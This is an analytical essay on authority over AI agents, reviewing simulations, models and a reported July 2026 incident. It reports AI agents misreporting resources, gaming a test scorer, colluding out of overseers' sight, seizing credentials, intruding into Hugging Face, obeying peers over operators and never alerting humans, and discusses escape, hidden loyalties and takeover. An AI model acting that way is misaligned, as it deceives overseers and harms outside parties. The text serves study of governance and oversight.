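For six models, the king misreported the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, usually understating it so that the subjects would take less. The power to lie shifted income towards the king in those models but did not clearly shorten the life of the pool.

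Borah ran each model only five times and set the models to choose their most likely words, so the runs were often identical and provide less evidence than five independent runs would. When Borah allowed more randomness, GPT-4o's survival rate under a king fell from 100% to 80%. The results are better evidence that models differ, and that most did badly as kings, than of how often any one model would fail.

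### Why the two rulers had opposite effects

Lake's exchange is worth more to a subordinate that would fare badly alone. Agents without a ruler in Dai's society faced constant robbery, so ending it was valuable to them. In SovSim, agents of equal standing already kept their pool from collapsing in 52 of 55 runs, so a ruler had almost nothing to improve. It also had no way to improve it, since the rules did not let it punish a subject that took too much or make up anyone's losses. The ruler had a right to take but no duty to protect its subjects, and they could not leave. SovSim is therefore better understood as a test of unchecked power than of protection.

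But the duty to protect can't be the whole explanation, because Dai's ruler also had the right to take everything. That ruler could rob only one subject a day, whereas a SovSim king could empty the whole society's pool in one move. Dai and colleagues also told agents that robbing their subordinates would bring them no extra fame. The measures also differed. Dai and colleagues counted acts of violence, while Borah measured how long the resource lasted, so a peaceful society whose ruler takes every harvest would look good only by Dai's measure.

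Nobody has yet isolated the effect of protection. An experiment could let SovSim's subjects steal from each other and compare a king who must repay the victims with one who doesn't have to. If protection matters, subjects should take less from the pool under the king who repays them.

SovSim isolates the effect of limiting a ruler, because the boss and the king differ mainly in how much they may take. Across the six models in which Borah compared the two directly, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds under a boss and 4.5 under a king. With GPT-5, it lasted 12 rounds under a boss and fewer than 4 under a king. The limit made the pool last longer without making the ruler any kinder. Keeping a ruler within such limits is a separate problem, and *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) models one approach to it.

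### Letting agents choose their leader

Selection might help by keeping bad rulers out of power. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of eight or 20 agents that harvested a renewable resource for up to six cycles. Before each harvest, the candidates proposed plans and the other agents voted. The winner's plan guided the group, and the winner reported on the harvest but could not enforce anything.

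The researchers told altruistic candidates to put the group first even at their own expense, prosocial ones to aim for the group's reward, individualistic ones to care about their own harvest, and competitive ones to do well at the group's expense. Across three models, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more than leaderless groups and survived more than twice as long. They also harvested 16.7% more than groups with a fixed leader and lasted 35.5% longer.

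The results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents with instructions to be truthful show what lies behind these averages.

| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected leader | 179 | 4.5 |
| Fixed prosocial leader | 221 | 5.8 |
| Fixed altruistic leader | 182 | 5.2 |
| Fixed individualistic leader | 165 | 3.2 |
| Fixed competitive leader | 101 | 1.1 |

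Agents did better under a good leader they could not remove than under elected leaders, but worse under a bad one than with no leader. Elections therefore helped mainly by protecting against a bad leader. Voters were good at spotting bad leaders, since they often gave competitive candidates no votes.

The comparison with leaderless groups is less reliable. In a group of eight with elections, four agents were candidates with assigned characters, and some of them were altruists who took very little for themselves. A leaderless group had no such members, so some of the benefit that Faulkner and colleagues attribute to elected leadership may come from adding generous agents.

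Groups with a fixed leader avoid most of this problem. Nine in ten GPT-4o groups with a fixed prosocial leader survived all six cycles, while none of the leaderless groups did. The leader had only a plan and a report, so force can't explain why the others held back. They may have accepted the leader's right to set a limit, or just needed somebody to suggest a number. Giving leaderless groups the same plan without saying who wrote it would help distinguish these explanations.

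An elected leader's advice was not enough when selfish agents could lie. In GPT-4o groups with one prosocial candidate and three self-interested ones, survival fell from 3.9 cycles to 1.8 when the instructions permitted deception, and the competitive candidate's average harvest rose from about 11 units to 24. That candidate could still harvest after losing an election, and the winner had no way to restrain it.

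### Managers, elections and oversight

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader who can punish. Five agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60% and is then split equally. An agent gets back only 0.32 tokens for each one it contributes, so each does best by giving nothing, although all would gain if everyone gave everything. The leader, a manager, sees each contribution and can spend one token to take three from an agent or give it three.

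Seyedin and colleagues report that xAI's Grok 3 contributed in 16% of cases without a manager and in every case with one. Alibaba's Qwen Plus rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%. But in this comparison, only the groups with a manager could exchange messages. In a separate test without a manager, messages alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5% to 95% and Qwen's from 0% to 62%. Messaging therefore seems to account for most of the increase.

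The manager's effect is clearer in groups that mixed five models and could talk whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, agents contributed in 99–100% of cases. Without one, the rate was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in every mix that included Qwen, and half a point lower in the mix that didn't. When both Qwen and Grok were present, their contributions drifted towards zero by the last round. But four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent contributing without a manager. A ruler with the power to punish may therefore be worth having once a group contains more unreliable members than the others can influence.

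Seyedin and colleagues report that agents earned similar amounts however their manager was chosen, averaging about 302 tokens under fixed managers, 295 under elected ones and 299 when the role rotated. Elections rarely removed a manager. Groups whose agents all ran the same model kept theirs in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. The researchers see this as a failure of democracy, in which challengers split the opposition vote. But the mixed groups were already cooperating almost perfectly, so their voters had little reason to want a change.

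This may also explain why elections mattered more in Faulkner's experiment, where the candidates had different aims and voters could tell them apart by their plans. When five copies of one model stand for election, voters have almost nothing to choose between. An authority staffed by copies of the same model would have the same problem, however often it held elections.

Paying the manager led agents to compete for an office meant to reduce competition for resources. When the job had no salary, only Claude and Qwen offered other agents private deals. When it paid five tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok offered them too, leaving GPT-4o as the only model that never did. The offers typically promised favours in return for votes, and the agents kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace.

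Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never broke a stated promise to contribute when everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, but they broke between 2% and 4.3% of such promises when punishment was anonymous. Qwen broke about 21% in both conditions. Publishing an authority's decisions may help keep mostly honest agents honest, but with at most five runs per condition, these differences are too small to rely on.

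The noise in the experiment can be much larger than that. Seyedin and colleagues ran what appears to be the same condition twice, with no manager and no messages, and Gemini agents contributed in 96% of cases in one set of runs and 55.5% in the other. The threshold for cooperation is also low, since contributing even one token counts.

### From role-play to deployed agents

These agents were playing games whose rules and payoffs appeared in their instructions, and small changes to such instructions can greatly affect behavior. In the shared fishery of *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, one sentence of framing affected how readily agents sacrificed themselves or each other. Stored resources also made agents much less inclined to exile members. This fits the idea that security reduces harshness, though having a stockpile is different from being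 promised help.

Models' training data includes writing about Hobbes and the tragedy of the commons, and an agent that recognises a famous problem may reproduce the outcome described there. This can happen even with neutral labels, because the structure of the game is still familiar. Deployed agents usually face less tidy situations. An agent that divides computing power among a hundred others may never see a payoff formula, and its operator may have told it to finish one job quickly rather than to maximise its own earnings. Abdullah X's experiment with requests for computing power is closer to that setting, but no agent in it ruled the others.

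Most of these societies also consisted of copies of one model. When Seyedin and colleagues put managers in charge of workers that ran on a different model, the workers' model largely determined whether they contributed, and the manager affected how much they gave. A ruler that does well over copies of itself may therefore do better or worse over agents from other developers. Newer models may also behave differently from those in these experiments.

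Role-play is more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. If a model empties a simple simulated pool as soon as nothing stops it, its operator has good reason not to give it unlimited control over a real one. Restraint in the game is weaker evidence that a model is safe, because the real system will contain temptations that the game left out. Faulkner and colleagues recommend testing agents extensively in an isolated copy of the system before letting them govern themselves there, then introducing them gradually under close monitoring. For an agent that will allocate computing power, the test should include a final round, since the king played by GPT-4o showed no sign of trouble until then.

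## What keeps the authority from exploiting its subjects

Borah's simulated kings mostly emptied the shared pool, and their subjects had no way to leave. If subjects can leave, the ruler loses something when one does, and the threat of that loss may deter the ruler from exploiting them. *The Delegation Dilemma* works out when it does. The threat weakens as the group grows, so it is weakest against authorities over the largest groups.

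### When leaving is a real threat

Agents in the model can act alone or join a group led by one of them, the centre, which decides for everyone. Running a group costs a fixed amount *k* per round however large it is, and all the members, including the centre, share this cost equally. An agent that acts alone pays the whole of *k*. A member other than the centre also loses *l* per round by giving up control. (The letters have new meanings here.) In a group of size *m*, such a member pays *k*/*m* + *l*, so joining an honest centre is worthwhile if

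*m* ≥ *k* / (*k* − *l*)

The centre can exploit a member by taking *d* from it every round. Members must stay for *L* rounds, and after each round the whole arrangement continues with probability *q*. An exploited member leaves at the next opportunity with probability *a*. If it leaves, nobody replaces it, so the centre's share of the fixed cost rises from *k*/*m* to *k*/(*m* − 1), an increase of *k*/[*m*(*m* − 1)].

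The centre therefore weighs what it can take during the *L* rounds against a higher share of the cost in every later round. Honesty is the better choice only if

*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ *a* · *k* · *q*^*L* / [*d*(1 − *q*^*L*)]

Suppose *k* = 30, *l* = 10, *a* = 0.8, *q* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.5. Joining is then worthwhile in any group of two or more. If members can leave after every round (*L* = 1), the right-hand side is 432, and the largest group in which exit deters exploitation has 21 members, because 21 × 20 = 420. If they must stay for five rounds, the right-hand side drops to 69 and the largest such group has eight members. Thirty agents would then need at least four centres for exit to deter exploitation in every group.

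Members of larger groups are harder to protect because the cost sharing that attracts them also reduces the centre's loss when one of them leaves. When one member of a pair leaves, the centre's share of the cost doubles from 15 to 30. In a group of eight it rises from 3.75 to 4.29, and in a group of 30 from 1 to 1.03. With a five-round commitment, exploiting one member brings the centre about 2.05 units on average, whatever the size of the group. The centre's expected loss from that member's departure is 2.53 in a group of eight, which exceeds the gain, but 1.97 in a group of nine and only 0.16 in a group of 30.

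The model takes the probability of leaving as given, but a member has reason to leave only if it has somewhere better to go. An exploited member of the group of 30 loses 11.5 units a round, while an agent on its own loses 30, so the member is better off staying if no other centre will accept it. Having several centres therefore makes the threat to leave believable, as well as keeping groups small.

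### Thirty agents and their centres

The researchers ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents that used GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of the two models they studied. In five, one randomly chosen agent began as the centre of a group containing all the others. In the other five, every agent began on its own. Exploitation was more serious than in the example, because it took 0.4 units a round when the fixed cost was only 1, which left a member worse off than acting alone. With these values, exit should restrain centres in groups of three to seven. The researchers made the threat of exit as reliable as they could by forcing every exploited member to leave after five rounds.

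Agents' ability to leave did not prevent exploitation. They joined large groups to save on costs, and the centres exploited them. The victims then left to join rivals or found new groups, some of which grew large in turn. At least two groups of three to seven members existed at the same time in 117 of the 200 five-round periods. But agents spent only about a quarter of their time in groups of that size, and some groups grew to 14 members.

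The starting arrangement seems to have had lasting effects. After the first period, members were exploited 52.9% of the time in the societies that began with one centre and 42.2% of the time in the others. In the societies that began with one centre, the centres took 104.4% of what agents saved by organising together, so the other members were collectively worse off than if they had all stayed alone. In the other societies, the centres took 91.9%.

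Exit failed largely because centres could attract new members. The model assumes that a departure is permanent, but in the simulations former members could return and other agents could take their place. The researchers allowed returns because 30 agents would otherwise run out of centres to try. Each agent also saw only how its own centre treated it, so a centre's victims could not warn newcomers. An authority with a small, well-informed membership might find its victims harder to replace.

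The researchers then gave the larger GPT-6 Sol 1,988 situations in which a Luna centre had decided whether to exploit. Sol began new exploitation in 41.8% of them and Luna in 31.8%, although the two were almost equally willing to become centres. In the 440 situations where only Sol exploited, Luna's explanations focused on the higher costs that would follow when members left, while Sol's focused on the newcomers who would replace them.

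Sol may have understood the situation better. If so, a more capable ruler would be harder to restrain through exit, because it would notice when the threat to leave was empty. But Sol only responded to situations that Luna's societies had produced. Nobody ran a society of Sol agents, whose members might have been more careful about whom they joined. When Luna did exploit members, it also targeted a larger share of those available to it, about 82% against Sol's 74%.

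### Audits, appeals and leaving together

The formula also shows which reforms would most strengthen the threat of exit. The table shows the effect of changing one feature at a time in the example with a five-round commitment.

| Change to the example | Largest group in which exit deters exploitation |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Exploited members always leave | 9 |
| Appeals recover half of what the centre takes | 12 |
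| Members can leave every two rounds | 14 |
| Members can leave every round | 21 |
| The centre immediately replaces half of those who leave | 6 |
| The centre immediately replaces 90% of those who leave | 3 |

Better detection of exploitation does little by itself, because the authority loses so little when a member leaves. Audits would help more if their results were public, since an authority known for exploiting its members would have trouble replacing them. Letting members leave more often has the largest effect, although an authority that plans servers and defences years ahead may need longer commitments.

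An audit is only useful if the auditor is independent, and telling an AI auditor to be objective may not make it so. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models how much a fictional company should cut from its research or marketing budget. A cut could raise the company's income enough to earn its chief executive a $250,000 bonus. Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when income was just below the bonus threshold than when it was just above. For models that reported to an external auditor, the difference was 4.3 points.

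The gap between the two groups is only marginally significant, and the models are now old. A follow-up gives better evidence of loyalty. The extra cut was 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the model's own supervisor and 4.2 points when it belonged to another executive. An AI auditor should therefore not report to the authority it audits. A separate reporting line may not be enough, though, because even the models working for the external auditor recommended larger cuts when a bonus depended on the cuts.

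Independent appeals, a common feature of the institutions proposed for AI agents, would reduce the centre's gain from exploitation. A court that could also fine the centre could deter exploitation without relying on members to leave. In the example, suppose a court catches exploitation as often as members would have left over it, and rules at the end of the five rounds. A fine of about 4.4 units per victim would then deter the centre in a group of any size. But somebody would have to restrain the court's own power over the centre.

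Members could also leave together. In the group of 30, one departure barely raises the centre's share, but if ten members left at once, it would rise from 1 to 1.5. If the ten were as likely to leave together as one victim is to leave alone, exploiting a single member would no longer be worthwhile. But if they formed their own group, each except the new centre would give up 13 units a round instead of 11. Each would lose 2 units to punish the old centre for taking half a unit from one of them, so each would have a reason to let the others protest instead.

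### Who should hold the right to leave

The delegation model has no overseers outside the game, so leaving harms only the centre. For a real AI agent, leaving can also mean escaping human control. An agent that copies itself to another server to avoid an exploitative authority acts exactly like one trying to avoid supervision. Overseers could not easily tell the two apart, and a badly behaved agent could claim to be a victim of exploitation.

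Giving the right to the agent's operator would be safer. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (Xie, 2026) analyses a similar right for developers. A developer that puts an agent on a platform invests in testing, connections to suppliers and a record of completed tasks. The platform can then raise its fees or send the agent less work, because the developer would lose much of its investment by moving. Economists call this hold-up, and developers that expect it invest less.

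Xie's remedy is to let the developer take a verified part of the agent's records and settings to another platform. The original platform can still change its prices or remove an unsafe agent, but it can't capture all the value of the developer's work. Under some conditions the platform itself profits from granting this right, because developers who are free to leave build better agents. The remedy also depends on the new platform accepting the records, which may be out of date if the agent's model has changed, or may contain data that the developer has no right to move.

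A person or company would then decide when an agent moves, and the agent would stay under supervision. But operators could also abuse the right to leave. Reid and colleagues distinguish environments in which several organisations share a set of rules from the open internet, which has no central authority. An operator that leaves a shared environment for the open internet may have escaped an unfair authority, a deserved suspension, or both. The right should therefore cover only moves to another authority that meets a common minimum standard, and any unresolved suspension should still apply there.

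An operator's interests also differ from its agent's. The operator might tolerate an authority that takes computing power from the agent, or threatens to erase it, as long as the work gets done. A right to complain to a human reviewer, but not to move itself to another authority, would give the agent some protection without letting it choose its own overseers. That right might not reassure an agent that expects the reviewer to side with the authority.

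### Dividing the authority

Another approach is to divide the authority's powers so that no part of it can exploit its subjects on its own. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes three branches. AI agents write the rules, software carries them out, and humans judge disputes. Each branch sees only some of the information. The agents that write the rules see how well the system performs but not the internal state of the software. The human judges see the audit trail and the votes but can't give orders to the other branches. Controls in the code enforce the separation.

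*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes spreading power more widely, among AI systems, people, states and companies. It suggests, for example, that people should be able to refuse the use of AI in their own area, much as environmental reviews let communities reject government projects. This would give some power to people who are neither the authority's members nor its staff.

Dividing an authority helps little if all its parts make the same mistakes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs. A fault in one company's model could therefore affect many organisations at once. Four centres that run on the same model might exploit their members in the same circumstances, and a member that left one would gain little by joining another. Using different models should help somewhat,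 since Luna and Sol made different choices about whether to exploit in roughly a third of the situations both faced.

### Can people oversee a ruler more capable than themselves?

Many proposals give humans the final say. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this may mean little if the ruler is far more capable than the humans. Theories of government, he writes, assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar mental abilities, and have never had to say so because it has always been true.

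The checks on an authority depend on its overseers' ability to evaluate it. Legislators may not follow all of a central bank's reasoning, but with the help of economists they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and eventually replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. Rost then imagines an AI system much more capable than any human institution, with a limited mandate that humans must renew periodically and can override. Even if the system were trying to do its job, as he assumes, its overseers could not follow its reasons, judge its answers or tell when it deserved to lose its powers, so all the checks would fail together.

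Rost thinks the best argument for a highly capable authority is that people could judge it by its results, as patients judge a doctor whose reasoning they can't follow. But people would need to know what would have happened otherwise, and a very capable authority may change the world so much that nobody can. It may also understand the measures of its success better than its overseers do, and be able to influence those measures.

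He also expects the ruler's mandate to grow. Legislatures may give it more tasks because it performs well, emergencies may lead it to exceed its powers, and few problems fall entirely within one mandate. Formal limits offer only some protection. In 2012, 12 national parliaments objected that a proposed European Union law on collective action, such as strikes, went beyond what the Union should decide. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the law lacked political support.

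Rost's imagined ruler fails four of the six requirements he tests it against, for reasons that better technology alone would not fix. Better institutions might solve two of these problems. Several AI systems could check one another so that everything did not depend on one, and independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the mandate. Rost argues that the other two problems need new political theory, because it is unclear how people could accept reasons they cannot understand as legitimate, or be free from domination by a ruler they cannot effectively challenge.

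A critic could say that he assumes his conclusion, since he takes his requirements from democratic theory and then applies them to a ruler that citizens can't understand. He answers that the same requirements give mixed results for existing institutions, so they weren't chosen to guarantee his conclusion. This is only partly convincing, because those institutions all depend on human overseers of ordinary ability, and their mixed results don't show that a far more capable ruler could ever pass. He is more persuasive when he asks people who would accept such a ruler what they would substitute for public reasons and the power to contest decisions.

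The argument is also a reason to keep the authority simple. The Controller in a governance graph can only make transitions that are on a published list, so a person can check its decisions without being as capable as the agents it governs. A fixed list works less well for defence against new kinds of attack, because it would soon be out of date. The agents under a highly capable authority might understand its decisions even when humans couldn't, and could report abuses. But humans would then have to rely on the agents' word, and the agents might be colluding with the authority.

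### When people capture the authority

Effective human control of AI agents can still be dangerous, depending on which humans have it. If one authority can inspect, suspend and restore most AI agents, a group that controls it could disable its rivals' agents and exempt its own.

Large institutions have always needed the cooperation of many people. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that AI systems could replace those people and be loyal to a single leader. That loyalty could be secret. The head of an AI company might instruct AI researchers to build it into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to their successors. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself. The paper is mainly about AI companies, governments and armed forces, but an authority over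 AI agents would have many of the same weaknesses.

Several of their safeguards would also suit it. More than one person should have to approve the most powerful actions, and different teams should control different stages of an AI system's development. Outside auditors need access to the system's training data as well as its answers. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, a team that could only question a model failed to find its hidden objective, while teams with access to the training data found it. A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but doing so would take time and might alert others.

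Davidson and colleagues also want AI systems to refuse orders that would help someone seize power. This is hard to reconcile with human control, since an AI system that refuses orders it considers illegitimate might also refuse to let people correct it. One answer is to let the system refuse orders to act but not orders to stop. An AI authority could then refuse to suspend a political party's agents, but would have no means of refusing to shut down. For military systems, Davidson and colleagues suggest an off-switch that does not depend on the AI system's own judgement. The risk is that people planning to seize power might begin by switching off the system that protects against them.

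### The case for one strong centre

A single centre takes far fewer resources to run than several. In the earlier example, four centres use 120 units a round and one uses 30. A member that the single centre exploits is better off than a member of an honest group of eight, because it gives up 11.5 units a round in total instead of 13.75.

The values from the simulations give the opposite result, because an exploited member of a group of 30 pays 1.03, while a member of an honest group of seven pays 0.74. A single centre is therefore better when an authority is expensive to run and can take only a little from each member. The model caps what the centre can take, but a real authority without rivals could raise that cap unless a court, a constitution or its own members stopped it.

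A single centre may also be safer. Several centres might compete for power, as the Cold War blocs did, and each might be too weak to stop the strongest agent. Operators could also move to whichever centre had the loosest rules. Davidson and colleagues make a similar case for centralising AI development, which could reduce racing between developers, allow more spending on safety and make the most capable systems harder to steal. They still oppose centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. A single project could be so far ahead that nobody else could audit it, and a hidden loyalty in its systems would spread to every institution that relied on them.

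An authority's tasks can be divided among several centres. One body could set minimum safety rules and keep the register of suspended agents, because neither works if operators can avoid it by moving to another centre. Competing centres could supply guaranteed computing power and settle disputes, since members can compare these services and leave if they are poor. Defence against attack is the hardest task to assign, because it gains the most from scale but would also be the most dangerous for a small group to capture.

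## Where authority over AI agents fails or does not reach

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had authority over these agents. It had set their tasks, owned the system they worked in and could shut them down, but it took eleven days to discover what they were doing.

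### How the agents organised themselves

The agents were taking a hacking test in which each task was to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

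On 8 July, an agent stuck on such a task left a request for help in a store of software packages that the other agents could reach. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research later reconstructed what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that within hours more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. By 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

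The agents invented conventions as they needed them. When the list of messages grew too long, one agent set up a mailbox for replies, but nobody used it. Another agent had the same idea five hours later, and this time others copied it. An agent could become the owner of a shared file, ask others to wait by posting HOLD, or block a proposal by posting VETO. After a case of mistaken identity on 13 July, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

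In one episode, an agent relied on precedent in a way that resembled customary law. A shared file had disappeared and its owner wasn't answering. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to the file. It checked how long an agent had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. Waiting for objections could also be a formality, as when another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and then went ahead.

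The agents also divided the work. One took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. Some agents recruited others for experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks. One recruit reasoned, "We should obey collective." METR noticed no free riding.

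### What protection would have changed

METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the intrusion at its busiest. Of these, 97 sought information about the program that scored the test, or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 sought credentials or infrastructure that might be useful to everyone. Another 25 were influenced by another agent's assignment or the division of labour, and 21 sought to help their peers; an agent could have more than one label. The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. But the interest in scoring was nearly universal, and OpenAI's own account is consistent with it.

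The agents cared about the scorer because of a mistaken belief about how it worked. Within hours they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task, but they had also read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version did not check how answers were obtained. The agents could have submitted their answers on the first day, and the intrusion did not improve their scores.

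None of these motives is fear of another agent. A guarantee against attack by rivals would have made almost no difference, because the agents were helping one another rather than competing. This matches the case in the earlier example of two agents that can attack each other where little is at stake between them but resources are very useful for their own goals. The 66 agents that wanted credentials or infrastructure fit the argument from instrumental convergence. Selection probably also contributed. OpenAI found that cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common during training that contributed to the main model, and that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour.

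The agents caused one another some trouble by overwriting files and confusing identities, so they invented ownership and signatures. A protector that solved those problems for them would have made the intrusion more efficient.

A different guarantee, a reward for honestly reporting a broken task, might have helped. An agent with an impossible task gets nothing for honest work, so it has little to lose by cheating. Suppose that passing is worth 1, that the agent thinks cheating will work with probability 0.3, and that an honest report earns 0.4. Reporting is then the better choice, because the agent can expect only 0.3 from cheating. The reward compensates the agent for restraint, much as Jervis expected guaranteed property prices to compensate people in Rhodesia.

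An agent with a 25% chance of solving a hard task would also do better by falsely calling it broken, so the reward must depend on someone confirming the report. If a checker accepts only one false report in five, a false report is worth 0.08, which is less than honest effort is worth. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward models for correctly identifying broken tasks or stopping safely. Confirming such reports will sometimes be hard, since the designers of this test accidentally included impossible tasks themselves.

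OpenAI could also have told the agents how it would score them. That would have removed the main reason for the intrusion, but the agents would presumably have submitted the answers they had obtained by cheating.

### Order among agents and authority over them

Törnberg treats the incident as an example of institutions that emerge from below, through shared practices rather than formal rules. The order among the agents served some of the functions people expect of institutions, and occasionally it even restrained the agents. One agent asked the others for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security. The first agent obeyed, although both were using illegitimately obtained access at the time.

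Lake's theory, in which supplying order earns authority, does not clearly distinguish this arrangement from a legitimate one. The agents that coordinated the work did supply order, but they had no accepted right to punish and relied on persuasion and pressure. Even if every agent had granted them that right, their authority would have existed only among the agents. OpenAI had not agreed to the agents' goals, and Hugging Face had no way to object to them. Similarly, the members of an AI Leviathan might all consider it legitimate while it attacked everyone else. For authority over agents to be legitimate, the operators who answer for them and the people they affect must also be able to recognise it.

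Many of the agents did not distinguish between the two kinds of authority. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because its instructions did not cover attacking an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans, and none of them did. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

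If an agent also obeys strangers, its obedience to its ruler is little evidence of the ruler's legitimacy. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents in some settings, and believes that the unauthorised collaboration grew out of this training. It is now training models to distrust instructions from agents that have no right to give them. If that works, it will matter for any institution that governs agents, because an authority can't rely on agents that will obey anyone else too.

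Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. Some agents refused, and one reasoned that the intrusion was "clearly unethical".

Clearer direction from humans might have restrained more of them. OpenAI later tested how readily its models compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. It found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This is encouraging, but OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the instructions and the software, and it does not say whether the effect would hold if hundreds of other agents were urging a model on.

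### Agents that answer to nobody

The July agents used outside services, but OpenAI could still stop them. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it shut down the model that had driven the intrusion and locked away the files needed to run it. An agent running on stolen or anonymously rented servers might have no operator who could do this.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a scenario for how such an agent might arise. One person could release a capable system without safeguards and tell it to survive and spread. It could then steal money online, as North Korea does, and pay to run copies of itself in scattered data centres. The paper also notes that ChaosGPT, an early agent built to cause harm, achieved nothing.

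An escaped agent would have almost no reason to accept an authority. In the earlier example, joining was worthwhile only if the chance that the protector would shut the agent down was below about 38%. For an escaped agent, that chance would be close to 100%, because a responsible authority would begin by shutting it down. The authority could offer an amnesty, but every other agent would then learn that it could benefit from escaping.

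A smaller offer might work alongside pressure. Suppose the authority promises to store the agent instead of deleting it, with a 20% chance that it will run again under supervision. With the payoffs from the earlier example, that offer is worth 13 to the agent, while staying independent is worth 40. The agent would surrender only if pursuit had reduced the value of independence below 13. The authority can reduce that value by cutting off the agent's servers and money, but doing so is coercion.

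Preventing escapes is more promising than negotiating afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking advanced AI chips and protecting models' learned parameters, so that fewer people can run a dangerous system unobserved. Both measures depend on the companies and governments that own the chips and the models. Agents that remain at large would limit how far everyone else could disarm. They would make the authority's protection more valuable to its members, but the authority would need enough power to provide it.

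Other agents will have operators who don't want to be found. OpenAI warns in its technical report on the incident that attackers will deliberately use groups of agents like this one, and calls the threat credible in the near term. Criminal operators would not register their agents, so penalties that depend on registration would mostly fall on honest operators.

### A race between owners

Two rival companies with perfectly obedient agents that never stole a credential or exceeded a limit could still use them to build more powerful systems as fast as possible. Order within each company might speed up both companies. It would not slow the race between them, just as order within the Cold War blocs did not stop the superpowers from arming.

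After the incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, at what it describes as significant cost. Its rivals had no obligation to do the same, although the problem was not limited to OpenAI. METR has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat. The pause shows that a developer can hold back without a common authority, at least after a public failure, but it is weaker evidence that a developer would keep holding back while competitors caught up.

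Openness can put a company at a disadvantage too. As Platformer points out, American law did not require OpenAI to reveal as much as it did, so a company that kept quiet about a similar incident could avoid the cost and embarrassment. METR acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its decisions in drafting and editing the report, though it stands by its conclusions.

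Governments face a similar problem with higher stakes. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivalry could lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

A simple calculation shows how a careful government could end up so far from Compton's standard. Let *r* be the risk of losing control if it races and *C* the cost of that loss. If it holds back, a rival gains dominance with probability *p*, at a cost of *D*. If racing removes the danger from the rival and holding back removes the danger of losing control, racing looks better when

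*r* < *pD* / *C*

If dominance by a rival is half as bad as losing control, and *p* is 0.6, the government will accept a risk of up to 30%. If reliable inspections reduce *p* to 0.1, the limit drops to 5%. The formula understates the danger to everyone else, because one country's loss of control could harm all the others. Five independent projects that each carry a 10% risk have a 41% chance of at least one failure.

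Hendrycks and colleagues would restrain such races through deterrence. Each state would threaten to sabotage any rival project that sought dominance, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by striking data centres. They think the major powers are already close to this situation. Deterrence might prevent a monopoly, but it would not give states a reason to disarm, since each would need spies and weapons good enough to make its threat believable. Another problem is that if agents like those in the July incident had broken into a foreign laboratory, its government could easily have mistaken the accident for the sabotage it had been told to expect.

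### What rival authorities could agree on

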